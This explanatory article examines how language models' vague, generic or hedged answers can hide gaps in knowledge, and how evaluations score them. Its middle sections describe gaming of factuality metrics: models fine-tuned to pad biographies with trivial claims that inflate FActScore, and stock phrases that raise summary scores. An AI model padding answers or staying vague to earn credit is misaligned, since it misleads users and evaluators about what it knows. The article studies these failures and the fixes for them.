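# Vague and generic answers from language models, and the gaps in ability they can hide

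## What vague, generic and hedged answers are

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, sometimes give answers that are true but tell the reader very little. These are harder to judge than answers that are plainly wrong. The model may lack the knowledge and get credit anyway, it may be saying only what it has grounds for, or its training may have rewarded safe wording. Some researchers hold that the larger problem is models inventing details when they should hold back. The dispute is hard to follow because people often use "vague", "generic" and "hedged" interchangeably.

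### Four answers to one question

*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) uses the question of where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born as a running example. The correct answer in its data is the Australian state of Victoria. The replies "Victoria" and "Queensland" are both specific, but only "Victoria" is correct. "Australia" is true but doesn't identify the state. A model that replies "I don't know" openly gives no information about the birthplace.

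"Australia" is a vague answer to this question because few facts could show it to be wrong. It would still be correct if Peiper turned out to come from Perth or Hobart. Specificity is the opposite of vagueness, and means how finely an answer picks out one possibility among the alternatives. Informativeness is how much a correct answer narrows what the reader had to consider possible, so it also depends on the reader. Someone who already knew that Peiper was Australian learns nothing from "Australia", although the answer is just as specific.

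A generic answer would fit many other questions or subjects equally well. If a model is asked where a cyclist comes from, "Australia" is vague but not generic, since it would be false of most cyclists. An answer can also be generic without being vague. Asked how to cook orecchiette, a model might reply "boil it for ten minutes in water with ten grams of salt per litre". Every part of that reply is exact and could be shown to be wrong, but it would fit almost any dried pasta.

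In *Lightweight Decoding Strategies for Increasing Specificity*, Gero, Petridis and colleagues (2021) measured how generic a model's text was separately from whether it made sense. They had GPT-2, an early language model, complete phrases such as "Cryptography is used by". Two doctoral students in computer science then scored each completion from 0 to 4 for how much sense it made and how specific it was to the topic. When the model searched for its most probable continuations, they averaged 3.67 for sense and 1.27 for specificity. One completion, from a run with random sampling, was "many applications", which is true but generic.

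Answers can vary in wording and still be uninformative. Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* that a system can rotate through "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you" without giving any information, while another conveys something with "I like music" but gives that same reply every time.

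A hedge is wording that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "may" or "some experts say". A hedged claim can still be specific. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) gives the example "Possibly the largest city in the US is Los Angeles", which is hedged, specific and, by population, wrong. A claim can also be vague without being hedged, as in "He was born in Australia".

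Abstention means openly declining to answer. An abstention need not be generic, as in "Peiper rode the Tour de France five times, but I don't know where he was born". A bare "I don't know" contains no hedge in the sense used here, because it makes no claim to weaken.

Jiang and his co-authors also offer a way to compare these answers. They treat a claim as a restriction on possible worlds, that is, on the complete ways things might be. "Victoria" allows fewer worlds than "Australia", and abstention allows all of them, so a less precise claim is a kind of partial abstention. A hedge instead leaves the set of worlds unchanged and weakens the speaker's commitment to the claim, often by an unclear amount. Even when a hedge includes a number, as in "I think there is an 80% chance", the number may describe how sure the model is without such answers being right 80% of the time.

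### Why a weaker claim is safer

If claim A implies claim B, as "born in Victoria" implies "born in Australia", then B is true whenever A is true, and B may also be true when A is false. So P(B) ≥ P(A), regardless of what else the model has learned.

The more probable a claim is, the less information it carries. Information is usually measured in bits as −log₂ P, where P is the claim's probability before anyone answered. A claim true of half the candidates carries 1 bit, and a claim true of one candidate in 1,024 carries 10. B is at least as probable as A, so it carries no more information. The philosophical version of this idea goes back to Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whose 1952 theory rests on roughly the same relationship, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* calls the inverse range principle.

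Choosing an answer involves two different probabilities, and it is easy to run them together. The P in the formula describes the reader's position before the answer arrives. The model's confidence describes how likely the claim is given what the model has picked up about this particular person. Multiplying a claim's information by the model's confidence gives the information a reader can expect to receive, if a wrong answer counts as zero. With invented numbers:

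| Answer | Information if true | Model's confidence | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Born in Victoria" | 10 bits | 30% | 3 bits |
| "Born in Australia" | 8 bits | 90% | 7.2 bits |
| "Born somewhere" | 0 bits | 100% | 0 bits |

The middle answer is best by a wide margin, because moving from the state to the country gives up only 2 bits and triples the chance of being right. The specific answer would win if confidence in Victoria rose above 72% while confidence in Australia stayed at 90%. A scorer who checks only whether the answer is true would rank "born somewhere" first.

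Counting a wrong answer as zero is generous, since false information usually does some harm. If each error subtracts c bits, "Victoria" is worth 3 − 0.7c and "Australia" 7.2 − 0.1c, while abstaining is worth 0. With a penalty of 5 bits, "Victoria" is worth −0.5, which is worse than abstaining, while "Australia" is still worth 6.7. Abstaining beats "Australia" only if the penalty exceeds 72 bits. In this example, a modest penalty for error is a reason to be less specific but hardly a reason to abstain. Abstaining becomes the better choice at a much smaller penalty when the vague claim is itself doubtful or carries almost no information.

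Psychologists have studied people making the same choice. Yaniv and Foster describe the precision of an estimate as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people answering from memory adjust how coarse their answers are to serve both aims. But in experiments by Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), people who knew little often gave more precise answers than their own confidence warranted, even though they could be as coarse as they liked. Apparently an answer wide enough to be safe seemed to them too uninformative to give. A "don't know" option gave them a way to avoid this conflict.

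### What a listener can infer from vagueness

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) treated the same conflict as a matter of conversational rules. He observed that talk is usually a cooperative effort and set out "maxims" that speakers expect one another to follow. Under the maxim of Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires. Under the maxim of Quality, they should try to say what is true, so they should not say anything they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. A speaker who has evidence for the country but not the state cannot follow both maxims when the exchange requires the state.

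Grice gives the example of two people planning a holiday in France. One wants to visit a friend and asks where he lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." Both know that this is less than the traveller needs. The listener assumes that the speaker is trying to help, and so concludes that the speaker does not know which town it is, even though the speaker never said so.

That inference assumes the speaker is cooperating, and Grice describes what happens when the speaker isn't. A speaker can openly opt out ("my lips are sealed") or quietly break a maxim, which may mislead the listener. The listener's background knowledge also matters. In another of his cases, a teacher writes a reference for a philosophy job that mentions only the candidate's excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher obviously knows more, so the reader takes how little the letter says as a verdict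 on the candidate, not as a sign of ignorance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paul Grice* notes that some critics find the maxims too loosely worked out and that others would derive them from more general principles. The basic conflict between Quantity and Quality remains in either case.

Srinivas and colleagues apply the scheme to language models. Their "Gricean retreat" is a move from a specific description to a more general one when the speaker is unsure. For example, a person who has barely heard of Peiper can still call him an Australian, a cyclist or a person. They label each answer twice, once for whether the truth entails it and once for how specific it is. If the correct answer is "Victoria", it entails both "Australia" and the less specific "a place".

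A reader can be less sure what to conclude from a chatbot's vague answer than from the reply in Grice's holiday example. If the answer gives only the country, a reader who needed the state may notice the missing detail and infer that the model doesn't know it, but a reader who would have been satisfied with the country has no reason to. Automatic scoring that checks only whether the answer is true doesn't treat the missing detail as a sign of ignorance. Masking occurs when the model lacks the knowledge asked for, its answer doesn't say so, and the scorer or reader gives it credit anyway.

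### Terms from scoring and training

Long answers mix true and false statements, so scorers often split them into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. Factual precision is the share of those claims that a chosen source supports:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures the share of claims in a model-written biography that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the requests the model did not decline. ChatGPT at the time scored 58% and declined 14% of requests. Every claim has equal weight, so "he had a career" counts as much as an exact date of birth. A biography with three safe claims, all supported, scores 100%, while one with 32 of its 40 claims supported scores 80%. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model may score higher by writing fewer facts or abstaining too often. *OpenFActScore*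 (2025) uses the same ratio and equal weights, while some other measures weight claims by how much information they carry.

Preference training moves a model towards answers that people, or a model imitating them, rate more highly. In the basic method described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. In the common version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer a to answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ turns any number into a probability. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model towards higher scores. The score predicts approval, so truth and detail affect it only as far as they influenced the people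 who compared the answers. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style.

### Early findings

People complained about empty answers from chatbots before chatbots were trained on human preferences. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, studied neural chat systems trained on film subtitles and Twitter conversations. Asked "what is your name?", the subtitle system ranked "I don't know" first and "My name is Robert" well below it. Four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its output, although only 0.45% of the training sentences contained "I don't know". Li and colleagues attributed this at least partly to the training objective, which favours the reply T that is most probable given the message S. A phrase that could follow almost any message scores well on this objective, while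 specific replies split the probability among themselves. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that dull responses resemble one another, whereas diverse responses differ in many ways. Li and colleagues instead selected replies by log p(T|S) − λ log p(T), which penalises replies that are likely after any message, with λ setting the size of the penalty. On the subtitle data, one version more than tripled the proportion of distinct words without retraining the original model, so the model could already produce more varied replies. These replies were no better informed, however, and when asked its age, the adjusted system offered "Twenty-eight", "Twenty-four" and "Five".

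*Can Language Models Be Specific?* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early benchmark for specificity. It contains more than 20,000 fill-in-the-blank tests built from the database Wikidata, each with two true answers, one more specific than the other. For example, Toronto is located in Ontario, or in Canada. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark about which answer was more specific in 97% of the cases checked. Five models, versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, gave the more specific answer the higher probability in 57% to 63% of tests on average, where 50% would mean no preference. None of them got above 50% on the location of places. When Huang and colleagues also blanked out the subject, the models often favoured the less specific answer, probably because the probability of "Canada" adds up across every place inside it. Adding a clause such as "which is located in" after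 the blank raised the largest RoBERTa model from 59% to 75% with no further training, so the lack of specificity was partly due to the wording of the prompt. Both this study and Li's work describe older systems. Li's chat models learned only from short exchanges, and Huang and colleagues already called the models they tested comparatively small. The results explain how likelihood can favour a safe phrase, but they are weak evidence about how assistants behave after preference training.

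## The view that vague answers hide what a model cannot do

On one view, vague answers mainly hide missing knowledge. If a model that never learned where Allan Peiper was born replies "Australia" and a grader marks the reply correct, the model's test score includes credit for a fact it never learned. This doesn't require any intent to deceive, because the concealment comes from how people and programs judge the answer. It would happen even if "Australia" were just the model's most probable output.

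### Three conditions for masking

A vague answer hides a gap in a model's knowledge only when the gap exists, the answer does not disclose it, and the scorer or reader still gives the answer credit. Many vague answers do not meet all three conditions.

A model may leave out a detail it knows. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, put 3,000 factual questions to 16 fairly small models. They asked each question once by itself and once inside a longer request that combined five of them. They attributed failure on both attempts to missing knowledge, and failure on only one to trouble retrieving something the model had stored. Almost every model got the same mark both times on 73% to 78% of the questions, and on the rest the mark depended on how the question was asked. A detail missing from a long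 answer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know it, and asking for that detail on its own is a better test.

An answer can also leave out a detail openly. "Peiper was Australian, but I don't know which state he came from" is no more specific about his birthplace than "Australia", but it doesn't hide the gap in the model's knowledge. A hedge such as "He was probably born in Australia" doesn't show whether the model can name the state.

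The same answer can hide a gap in a model's ability in one test but not in another, depending on whether the grader accepts it. If the question was about the state and the grader marks "Australia" wrong, the model's ignorance shows up as an ordinary error.

### Why vague answers escape correction

People usually discover that an answer is wrong because it conflicts with something else. If a model says Peiper was born in Queensland, the answer conflicts with records that give his birthplace as Victoria, so a reader who looks him up or a grader who has the right answer will notice. The error can then lead to a complaint, a lower score or a new training example. If the model says only that he was born in Australia, the answer agrees with those records, so nobody has a reason to look further.

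Vague answers can have a large effect on test scores. Suppose two hypothetical models answer the same 100 questions. Model A knows 60 of the answers and responds vaguely to the other 40, and 36 of those vague answers are true. Model B knows 80 and guesses at the other 20, getting 2 right. A grader who checks only for truth gives A 96 and B 82. A grader who also requires the detail asked for gives A 60 and B 82. The lenient grader therefore ranks A above B, although B knows more. Lenient grading also reveals only 4 of A's 40 gaps to its developer, while B's developer can study 18 of B's 20.

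False answers at least give developers errors to find when they want to know what a model can do. But B's 18 false answers may do more harm than A's 36 vague ones, so this doesn't make B the better model to use.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Neither company accepts "it was true" as a full account of honesty.

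OpenAI announced the latest revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision organises the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An earlier update, in August, had added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). On a natural reading, a model falls short of this standard if it answers "Australia" when asked for the state and doesn't mention that it doesn't know the state, even though it has said nothing false. It would meet the standard by admitting this, even if its answer were no more specific.

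It is less clear how well the Spec would guide a model through such a case. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Choosing between a broad answer and an admission of ignorance is often difficult, because a broad answer may be all the user wanted. Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI's warning against models that optimise for immediate approval. This warning applies to vague answers too, since a smooth general reply may please a reader who doesn't notice what is missing.

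Anthropic's counterpart for its Claude models is *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026). An online summary with the same title gives its standard of honesty as truthful, calibrated, non-deceptive, non-manipulative and "free of epistemic cowardice". Epistemic cowardice usually means staying vague or noncommittal to avoid controversy or to placate someone. The term covers a model that won't state a view it has, but not one that doesn't know Peiper's home state. The requirements to be calibrated and non-deceptive are the ones that apply to missing knowledge. The constitution also treats excessive caution as a risk on a par with harm and dishonesty, so a safe but empty reply still carries risk for Claude.

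These documents set out what the companies want. Whether a vague answer costs a model anything in practice depends on the graders.

### How short-answer tests let vagueness through

TruthfulQA, a benchmark published by Lin, Hilton and Evans in 2022, tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could get a perfect score for truthfulness by replying "I have no comment" to every question. The benchmark therefore scores informativeness separately, and a model has to be both truthful and informative to do well on it.

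A separate score works well against replies that give no information. An answer like "Australia" is harder to grade because it gives some information, and the grader has to decide how much is enough. In many newer tests, the grader is a language model that receives the question, a reference answer, the answer to be graded and written rules for comparing the two answers.

The rules that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues wrote for their judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, show how hard it is to decide when a vague answer is correct. An answer is correct if it meets any one of four conditions, one of which is headed "Correct Vagueness". One of its examples is the question of what literary criticism is. The reference answer is the study, evaluation and interpretation of literature, and "the analysis and interpretation of written works" passes. Few people would object, because that is close to a paraphrase.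 Another example asks into what a shape must be divided to be symmetric. The reference answer is "Two or more identical pieces", and an answer of two halves passes, although it drops the requirement that the pieces be identical.

The remaining example comes closest to masking. The question is how a certain fractal-like shape arises, and the reference answer is "Finite subdivision rule", a particular mathematical procedure. The grading rules accept as equivalent the reply that fractals come from repeating a pattern at different scales, but the two don't mean quite the same thing. Someone who had never heard of finite subdivision rules could give that reply, and it would fit almost any question about how a fractal forms. If the model lacks knowledge of the procedure, this example meets all three conditions for masking.

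Under the rules, only the closest match should pass when a question expects one exact answer, as questions in science and history often do. An answer more general than the reference passes only if it answers the question accurately and keeps the facts that the question requires. "Australia" should therefore fail when the reference is "Victoria". But the judge has to decide which questions expect an exact answer, and the fractal example is lenient on a technical question. This decision may often be difficult, because 1,929 of the 3,000 questions ask for definitions, properties, equations or concepts, and it is less obvious how exact these answers must be than it is for names.

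Some leniency is reasonable, because a grader that required the exact wording of the reference would fail many correct answers. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues developed their conditions step by step on 50 samples and then tested them on 50 others, where the judge agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of the answers to single questions and 94.8% of those in longer replies. This suggests that the judge was consistent, but agreement would also be high if both accepted the same loose answers. The judge did reject many answers, since most models scored only 30% to 50%. But it gave each answer only a 1 or a 0, so we can't tell from the marks how many answers passed because of the vagueness condition.

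### Biographies made of trivial facts

In longer answers, vague claims can also dilute errors. If a source supports s of an answer's m claims, adding n trivial but true ones changes its factual precision from s/m to:

(s + n) ÷ (m + n)

A biography with 12 supported claims out of 20 scores 60%. Adding 20 trivial claims such as "he was a person" raises the score to 32 out of 40, or 80%, though the eight errors remain and the reader learns nothing new. Some metrics penalise short answers, but that doesn't prevent this problem because padding makes the answer longer.

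In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first used prompts to test how generic a model's answers could become. Asked for an ordinary biography of the French footballer Adil Rami, ChatGPT wrote that he was a central defender, described his style of play and mentioned his time at AC Milan. They then asked it for "something tautological, obviously true and easily verifiable" about Rami, repeated in different words. It replied that he was a professional football player, was part of a football squad and was a player in a football league. Each claim is easy to support, but together they establish only that he played football professionally.

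A model that writes tautologies on request is doing what the user asked, so Jiang and colleagues then trained models to write such text in response to a normal request. They chose five people and wrote two short texts about each by hand. One made claims true of nearly anyone, for example that the actor Song Kang has a name and won't live forever. The other repeated a single easy fact in many forms. Using these as examples, they had Mistral-7B, a small open model, generate more texts of both kinds about people from a new collection of 1,024 biographies. They fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B and the much older GPT-2 on the generated texts, each paired with the ordinary request for a biography that Min and colleagues had used for FActScore.

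Both models learned the trick. The table gives their FActScore results with and without CORE, the correction that Jiang and colleagues propose.

| Model and type of biography | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.68% |
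| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.35% |

The GPT-2 result is the most damaging to the metric. GPT-2 is far weaker than Mistral-7B, but after training on trivial claims it scored 28 points higher than Mistral's real biographies, with text that conveyed almost nothing about anyone. A trivial claim such as "He has a name" requires no knowledge of the person. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because a model must know at least one true fact about the person to gain from repeating it. If the model picks a false one, it repeats the error.

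Trivial claims also raised scores under other ways of checking. SAFE, a method that compares claims with search results instead of Wikipedia, scored Mistral's ordinary biographies at 61.7% and its trivial ones at 84.8%. The gains were smaller on other subjects. Mistral's score rose from 81.5% to 88.7% on culture and entertainment, and only from 83.4% to 83.6% on medical questions. Ordinary answers on these subjects already scored about 80% or more, so there were fewer errors for trivial claims to offset. Scores rose most for biographies, where Mistral's ordinary answers were least reliable, as one would expect if trivial claims hide missing knowledge.

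In a further experiment, Jiang and colleagues took the supported claims from ordinary biographies, had a model rewrite about half of them to be false, and merged the claims back into prose. They then appended sentences from the models trained on trivial or repeated claims. Fewer than ten added sentences were enough to raise the falsified biographies' FActScore above that of the originals.

Mistral-7B produced all these scores by splitting the texts into claims and checking them, and Jiang and colleagues did not collect human judgements to compare the scores with. Mistral-7B's scores correlated closely (0.95) with GPT-3.5's on Min and colleagues' original data. The direction of the results hardly depends on the checker, since any competent checker should accept a true claim like "she has a name".

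### Filtering out the trivial claims

After the text is split into atomic claims, CORE selects a subset and passes only that subset on to be checked against the source.

To avoid counting repeated claims, CORE first uses a separate model to check every pair for entailment. If one claim entails the other, CORE can keep at most one of them. For example, "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" entails "Michael Collins was a pilot", so CORE can't count both. Similarly, twenty ways of saying that Rami plays football count as one claim.

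It then needs a way to choose which claims to keep. Jiang and colleagues give each claim c a weight:

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

H is a list of statements that are true, or nearly so, of any subject of that kind. For biographies, it includes the statements that the subject is a person, breathes, exists and is known by somebody. P(c | H) is the probability of the claim c given those statements. The weight is the measure of information from the previous section, with H in place of what the reader already knows. If a claim follows from H, its probability is 1 and its weight is 0.

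In practice, a language model fine-tuned to estimate such probabilities compares each claim with the statements in H one at a time, and CORE uses the lowest resulting weight. CORE also subtracts a small amount from every weight, so that a claim with a weight of 0 becomes slightly negative and is left out. It then chooses the set with the highest total weight that contains no two claims linked by entailment. A minimum share of the chosen claims must follow from the sentences they came from, because the splitting step sometimes distorts the answer's meaning.

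The weights matter most where claims overlap. With equal weights, CORE might keep "Michael Collins was a pilot" and discard the full sentence about Apollo 11, since either counts as one claim. With information weights, it keeps the full sentence because it contains more information. The weights also prevent an answer from gaining credit by covering every possibility. Suppose an answer includes the claims that a coin lands heads, that it lands tails, and that it lands heads and tails. Jiang and colleagues report that the unadjusted score is 50%. CORE keeps only the combined claim, which is so improbable that it outweighs the other two together. Because that claim is false, the score falls to 0.

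The weights determine only which claims are kept. Those claims count equally towards the final score, as in FActScore. Other fixes change the score itself. F1@K, for instance, also requires a certain number of supported facts.

As the table shows, Mistral's ordinary biographies again score higher than its trivial ones under CORE, and GPT-2's trivial ones score almost zero. Mistral's trivial texts still score 36.2%, presumably because they include some real facts about the people. Using two other models to judge entailment made little difference to the scores, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless caution that CORE depends on the quality of such models and won't prevent every way of inflating a score.

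CORE also doesn't filter out the original example. "Peiper was born in Australia" is false of most people, so the claim gets a substantial weight and is kept. If the biography doesn't name the state, CORE has no more specific claim to select instead. CORE removes claims that are close to empty, but the claims that most easily hide a gap in ability are informative in general and too vague only for the particular question.

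### Content-free phrases in summaries

Text that makes no claim about the subject, like claims that are trivial but true, can raise the score on some automatic metrics. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, examined six metrics for judging whether a summary agrees with the document it summarises. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common among the highest-scoring summaries, and from these took the sentence fragment "the document discusses".

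Replacing an entire summary with a fixed phrase of this sort raised the average score by more than 0.2 on four of the six metrics, whose scales run from 0 to 1. Appending the phrase to the real summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting actual errors did on those metrics. In one example, which Ramprasad and Wallace picked for its effect, adding "The document discusses." to a summary that said water has "structural memory" raised its score on the MiniCheck metric from 0.005 to 0.49.

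Another of their tests is closer to the padded biographies. They took summaries containing errors and appended random sentences from the source document, which were accurate but corrected nothing. Scores still rose on most of the metrics, often by as much as they did when someone fixed the errors.

The exception was a method that prompts a general model, GPT-4o-mini, to rate the summary. Its ratings barely changed when Ramprasad and Wallace added the stock phrases, but they depend partly on the model's prior knowledge. When the source documents were altered to contradict well-known facts, the model rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unaltered documents. So using a capable model as the judge can remove much of the reward for filler, but its ratings may then measure something other than agreement with the source.

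### From rigged models to ordinary ones

This evidence makes a strong case that masking is possible and that common ways of scoring would miss it. It is much weaker evidence of how often masking happens, because the researchers produced these examples deliberately. Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write that people have names, and Ramprasad and Wallace added the stock phrases to the summaries themselves.

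The ordinary biographies in the CORE study give a rough idea of how much padding one normal model produces. If Mistral-7B routinely padded its answers with trivial or repeated claims, removing them should lower its score substantially. On biographies, the score fell by 4.4 points with FActScore and 0.4 with SAFE, and on culture and geography it fell by less than 2. Only the medical score fell much, from 83.4% to 71.3%. Some of that drop may reflect real padding, since medical advice is full of statements that fit any patient. The filter, which needs a list of what is obvious in each field, may also have discarded useful medical claims along with the empty ones.

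These figures cover a single small model from before 2025, and training could change the results. Jiang and colleagues note that researchers have already trained models to score higher on metrics like FActScore. Such training might unintentionally make a model's answers less detailed. A drop in score alone doesn't show that vague answers are masking missing knowledge, because a model may write "he had a successful career" about someone whose career it could describe in detail. To find out whether the model lacks that knowledge, someone would have to ask it for the details.

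## The view that a less specific answer is the honest one

A vague answer can also be the most accurate report of what a model knows. On this view, a model that is sure of the country but not the state should answer "Australia", as a careful person would. A grader who marks that answer as a complete failure understates what the model knows.

### Knowing the year but not the day

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 in December 2023 when the American economist Mark Bils was born. On different attempts the model answered 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. The correct date is 1 December 1958, so all three answers had the right year but the wrong day and month. The model had apparently learned the year and made up the day and month, perhaps because it imitated the full dates common in its training text. It could have avoided the error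 by answering "1958".

Standard scoring does little to reward a model for giving a less specific answer. If a grader compares replies with Bils's full date of birth, "1958" is marked wrong, so a model that gives the correct year scores no better than one that invents a date. Answering "I don't know" doesn't help the reader either, because it leaves out the year. Yona and colleagues point out that a person asked for a celebrity's date of birth may give only the year or the decade.

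Unnecessary detail can also be expensive. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, recall that when Google launched its chatbot Bard in February 2023, Bard claimed in a demonstration that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Such pictures had existed for nearly two decades. Google's parent company then lost about $100 billion in market value. A claim that the telescope had taken pictures of such planets would have been true and still worth reading.

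Hedging wouldn't fix the error, since "probably 22 March 1958" still gives the wrong date. "1958" is a plain statement that a reader or another program can use as it is.

### Giving credit at several levels of detail

To stop scoring from punishing such answers, Yona and colleagues propose a form of testing called GRANOLA QA, short for "granularity of labels". Each question comes with an ordered list of correct answers, from fine to coarse. For Bils, the list could be "December 1, 1958", "December 1958" and "1958". The scorer finds the finest answer on the list that matches the model's reply and notes its position, i. Accuracy is 1 if the reply matches at any level and 0 otherwise. Informativeness is 0 if nothing matches, and for a match at level i it is:

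exp(−λ(i − 1))

λ controls how fast the credit falls. If λ is 0.5, the three levels receive 1, 0.61 and 0.37, so "1958" gets full marks for accuracy and 0.37 for informativeness. As λ approaches 0, a coarse answer scores almost as high as a fine one.

Reporting both numbers goes a long way towards preventing masking, which accuracy by itself would allow.

Yona and colleagues built 12,452 such questions from an existing dataset about people, places and works. They gave Google's PaLM 2-L short descriptions from Wikidata and had it write the coarser answers. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list runs from Westcliff-on-Sea to Essex to England. The list should exclude trivial answers, which they define as those someone could write without knowing whom the question is about, such as "Earth" for a birthplace. They checked 124 questions by hand and found every answer correct, although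 6% of cases included a trivial one, such as "a music label" for the question of which label represents a singer.

The formula counts steps down the list, but the steps can differ greatly in size. Asked who August von Hayek's child was, a model can answer "Friedrich Hayek" or, one level down, "an economist". That step counts the same as the step from Westcliff-on-Sea to Essex, though "an economist" identifies the child far less precisely than "Friedrich Hayek" does.

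A more flexible comparison with a single reference answer can still give low scores to correct but less specific replies. Yona and colleagues tried BLEURT, a program that rates how similar two texts are in meaning. Replies that matched the most specific answer averaged 0.83. Correct but less specific replies averaged 0.28, hardly more than the 0.26 for wrong ones. A scorer using BLEURT would therefore rate a reply that gives the right country about the same as one that gives the wrong country.

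### Stating what several answers share

Fairer scoring, which gives credit for less specific answers, raises a model's accuracy only if the model gives such answers. Yona and colleagues tested two sizes of PaLM 2, a model family from 2023. When the models answered in the ordinary way, this scoring raised their accuracy by only about 5 points, because they seldom gave less specific answers.

Yona and colleagues therefore added a method for producing coarser answers, Decoding with Response Aggregation, or DRAG. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A language model then reads the answers and states what they have in common, or "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. Given the three dates for Bils, it should return "1958". With DRAG, crediting coarser answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average.

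The results for PaLM 2-M, the smaller of the two models, show where the gain came from. The figures below are approximate, and the last column is the remainder after subtracting the others.

| Method | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right but coarse | Right and fully specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answering | 50% | 0% | 5% | 45% |
| Model may abstain | 35–37% | 20% | 5% | 39% |
| DRAG | 35–37% | 7% | 20% | 37% |

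The comparison between DRAG and abstention is the best evidence for this view. Their error rates are about the same, but DRAG gives readers something true in many cases where an abstaining model gives them nothing. Compared with ordinary answering, DRAG adds about 15 points of coarse correct answers and loses about 8 points of specific ones, so it must have made some correct answers less specific. On these rough figures, DRAG is an improvement only if a coarse answer is worth more than about half as much as a specific one. Yona and colleagues report that informativeness rose overall.

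Yona and colleagues also sorted the questions by how many people visit the subject's Wikipedia page. The accuracy of PaLM 2-L with DRAG fell steeply for obscure subjects under standard scoring, but levelled off when coarser answers also got credit. They conclude that the model contains some information about obscure people, only in less detail.

They acknowledge a less flattering explanation, which is that coarse answers are easier to guess. A model that has learned nothing about a person with a Russian-sounding name can answer "Russia" and often be right, but it would have little chance of guessing the city. The levelling-off could therefore reflect good guessing as well as coarse knowledge, and the accuracy figures can't separate the two. Such a guess may still help the reader, but it doesn't support the claim that standard scoring understates what the model knows about that person.

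### Weakening one claim at a time

DRAG was designed for questions with one short answer. A biography can contain fifty claims, some well founded and others invented, and a model may be sure of only half of a sentence. Goren and colleagues address this with Selective Abstraction, which adjusts each claim separately.

The model first answers as usual and splits its answer into atomic claims. It then rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100. For every claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of weaker versions, changing one detail at a time so that each version follows from the one before. For Marie Curie, the series might go from "was born in Warsaw, Poland" to "was born in Poland" to "was born in Europe", with leaving the claim out as the last option. The model also rates these versions, and is told to give a weaker version at least as much confidence as a stronger one.

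The method keeps the most specific version whose rating exceeds the threshold. Suppose the ratings for Curie are 70, 92 and 97. A threshold of 90 keeps "Poland", a threshold of 95 keeps "Europe", and a threshold of 98 removes her birthplace. Finally, the model rewrites the selected claims as continuous prose.

The ladders seem sound. Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps by hand and found that 96.2% were both less specific than the previous version and implied by it.

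### Measuring what a weaker answer keeps

To judge the results, Goren and colleagues measure both the error that remains and the information that survives. Risk is the share of claims that a fact-checking program could not support from Wikipedia, or 1 minus factual precision. Coverage compares the edited answer with the original:

coverage = information in the edited answer ÷ information in the original answer

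They estimate the information in a claim from how many people it fits. If E is the set of all people and E_c is the set of people for whom claim c is true, then:

I(c) = 1 − log|E_c| ÷ log|E|

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London, so "born in London" scores about 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores 0.28, while "is a person" fits everyone and scores 0. The score is closely related to information measured in bits. Singling out one person in Wikidata takes about 23.6 bits, and "born in London" supplies about 9.2 of them, which gives the score of 0.39 (9.2 ÷ 23.6). For claims about cities or books, the method counts cities or books instead. Unlike GRANOLA's levels, these scores can be compared between claims on unrelated subjects.

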